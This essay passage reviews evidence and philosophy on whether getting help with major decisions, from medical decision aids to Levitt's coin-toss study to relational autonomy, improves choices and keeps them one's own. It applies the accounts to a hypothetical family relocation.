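The largest set of trials on help with substantial choices comes from medicine. A *decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a patient's options, with their benefits and risks, and helps the patient work out what matters most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, combines 209 trials that compared decision aids with usual care. The trials had 107,698 participants and covered 71 decisions, including joint replacement and cancer treatment.

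Patients who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were probably also 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, though the evidence for this was less certain. They were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Consultations in which patients used the aid lasted only a minute and a half longer.

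In the trials, decision aids improved the process of deciding, but patients who used them didn't regret their decisions any less. Perhaps most patients would have been content with their choice anyway, or perhaps regret depends more on how the treatment turns out than on how well the patient understood it. Since a patient can read a decision aid alone, much of this evidence fits the individualist view that help consists of good information.

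*AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making* lists four standard elements of shared decision-making: at least two people take part, both give information, they deliberate together, and they agree on a decision. Evidence of its benefits is mixed. *A systematic review of the effects of shared decision-making*, from South Korea, reports favourable results in five of the six studies of patient satisfaction. For type 2 diabetes, *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies that found little evidence that sharing decisions helped patients to take their medicine or control their blood sugar.

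In *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 15 trials from intensive care, where relatives often have to decide for a patient who can't. Some hospitals held structured family meetings, while others provided decision tools or brought in ethics or palliative care specialists. None of this clearly affected how many patients died, how depressed or anxious their relatives became, or the quality of decisions as measured in the trials. Among patients who died, stays in intensive care were very slightly shorter with these interventions.

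Mortality is an odd measure of these decisions, because a family may rightly stop a treatment the patient wouldn't have wanted. The comparison groups received routine care, in which doctors normally talk to relatives, so the trials tested whether more organised sharing improves on ordinary conversation. They didn't test whether families should leave the decision to one person.

The economist Steven Levitt studied what happens when chance, rather than anyone's judgement, settles a choice. NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016) describes how he invited people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on his website. Their questions ranged from whether to divorce to whether to change their hair colour. They tossed more than 20,000 coins, and Levitt followed up two and six months later.

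*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) used coin tosses to give people random advice on important decisions, such as whether to leave a job or a relationship. People who made a change were happier afterwards, but they may have been the ones with better prospects. Comparing people by the advice they received avoids this problem because the advice was random. Those advised to change were more likely to do so, more satisfied with their decision, and happier six months later.

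Not everyone obeyed the coin, so we have to work out the effect of changing from the difference between the two groups. Suppose 60% of those told to change did so, 35% of those told not to change did so anyway, and the first group was half a point happier on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only through the decision, the extra 25 changes per 100 people produced the whole difference, and each raised happiness by an average of 0.5/0.25 = 2 points.

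According to standard theory, people who are truly torn should be equally happy on average whichever option they take. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious, and in *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) he recommends choosing the change whenever you can't decide.

That rule goes further than the evidence. The participants were volunteers who had found his website and were willing to consult a coin, and those who were pleased with a change may have been more willing to answer the follow-up. The causal result applies only to people whom the coin could sway, not to someone who has good reasons to stay. The happiness measured is also the chooser's own, as New Person reports it. If the woman tossed a coin and moved, she might be happier in six months while her child was miserable.

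A coin can also help people discover what they want. *Big Decisions* quotes a poem by Piet Hein, who advises people to spin a penny because, while it is in the air, they suddenly know what they are hoping for. The woman could ignore the result and still learn something from being disappointed by it.

### Whether a shared choice is less one's own

Grossmann and colleagues found that people in nearly all their samples expected to feel better about themselves if they relied on their own intuition or reasoning than if they followed advice. People may think a choice is less their own when others help make it.

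On one common view of autonomy, which the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin helped to develop, a choice is a person's own if they endorse the motives behind it when they reflect. Where the motives came from matters less. This view is individualist, but it allows other people to influence the choice. If the partner shows the woman that the move would disrupt the exams, and she decides to stay for that reason, the decision is still hers. If the partner sulks for two weeks until she gives in, the decision is much less her own. The partner changed her mind in both cases, but only in the first could she have rejected the partner's reason if it had been a bad one.

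Defenders of *relational autonomy*, the subject of a 2000 collection of that name edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, think the common view leaves too much out. People learn to trust their own judgement because others take it seriously, and can lose that trust if others keep dismissing it. If the woman's family had always laughed at her plans, she might sincerely endorse staying at home without ever having considered whether she could do the job. She wouldn't discover this by reflecting alone, because her low opinion of herself would shape her reflection too.

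An individualist can accept that other people help to cause autonomy, just as good schools help to cause literacy. Some relational theorists go further and claim that certain relationships are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana argues that a person who lives under someone else's control isn't autonomous, however willingly they accept it. John Christman objects that under this view, people who have thought carefully and chosen an obedient life, for instance in a strict religious order, wouldn't count as autonomous. Others could then feel entitled to overrule them for the sake of their autonomy, even though respect for autonomy is supposed to protect people from being overruled.

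Andrea Westlund offers a version that avoids some of this difficulty. On her account, a wife who always defers to her husband can be autonomous, but only if she is prepared to answer for her deference when someone challenges it. She is not autonomous if she can only repeat what her husband wants. The account therefore allows her to choose a traditional life. Critics can reply that some thoughtful people don't like explaining themselves, and that a woman who tells a prying colleague her reasons are private hasn't lost control of her life.

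Relational views also have a practical risk. A doctor who accepts that patients decide through their relationships may let a forceful son speak for his mother. The same view gives the doctor a reason to ask whether the relationship supports the mother's judgement or replaces it, but that is hard to find out with the son in the room. A private conversation with her is a sensible safeguard, even if she then chooses to let him decide.

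Involving others doesn't in itself make a choice less one's own. That depends on whether they offer reasons to consider or penalize disagreement. With the job offer, the woman should be able to say no to her partner without being punished, and the partner and the teenager should be equally free to say no to her.

### The job offer under each account

None of the accounts of reasoning comes with a set of instructions, but each suggests a different way to handle the offer.

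| Account | When she forms a view | Whom she asks | What she asks for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Her values first, her forecasts after hearing others' | People with the best information | Facts and estimates | She does |
| Interactionist | Early, so that others have a case to attack | People who disagree but want a good outcome | Objections | She does, once she has answered them |
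| Distributed | After everyone has said what they know | Everyone who holds part of the information | Facts and a judgement on each condition | The family, by an agreed procedure |
| Emotion as a guide | After trying out the new life | People who have recently moved | What daily life has been like | She does, after checking where her feelings come from |

The accounts conflict most over when she should form a view. An interactionist would have her argue for moving and let her partner attack the plan. But once she has an opinion, she is likely to discount what other people tell her. The best order depends on the question. To estimate costs and rents, she can write down her own figure, collect several others, and average them all with equal weight. This keeps the estimates independent and prevents her from favouring her own. To find out whether the plan has a fatal flaw, she needs someone to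 attack it, because an average is no help.

The best person to ask also depends on what the woman wants to know. A friend in the new city has no stake in the decision and may describe the schools fairly, but a partner who doesn't want to move will search harder for objections, such as reasons the partner couldn't find work there. The same motive makes the partner's forecasts unreliable. To learn how such moves turn out, the woman should look for families who moved back as well as those who stayed, because most of the families she meets in the new city are ones for whom the move worked.

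She should ask for a verdict only when the adviser knows much more than she does and the question has a right answer. If a tax adviser says she would owe tax in both places, she would be unwise to average this with her own guess. The adviser can't tell her whether the move is worth it. A friend who says "You should go" has combined facts about the city with the friend's own values, and she can't separate the two unless she asks for the friend's reasons.

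Being the best reasoner in the family wouldn't entitle the woman to accept a new life on her partner's behalf. The offer involves several decisions. She should decide whether to take the job, and her partner should decide whether to leave their own work and choir. Both parents should decide where their teenage child will live, after hearing from the child, who will bear much of the burden and can't easily leave if the move goes badly.

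An individualist would have her treat the partner's answer as a fact to plan around. Under the distributed account, the couple would first agree which conditions have to hold, such as a school with the same syllabus and work for the partner, and then judge each one together. If the partner refuses to move, the individualist approach may end with the woman taking the job and coming home at weekends, while the distributed one may end with the couple asking the firm to hold the post for two years, until the exams are over.
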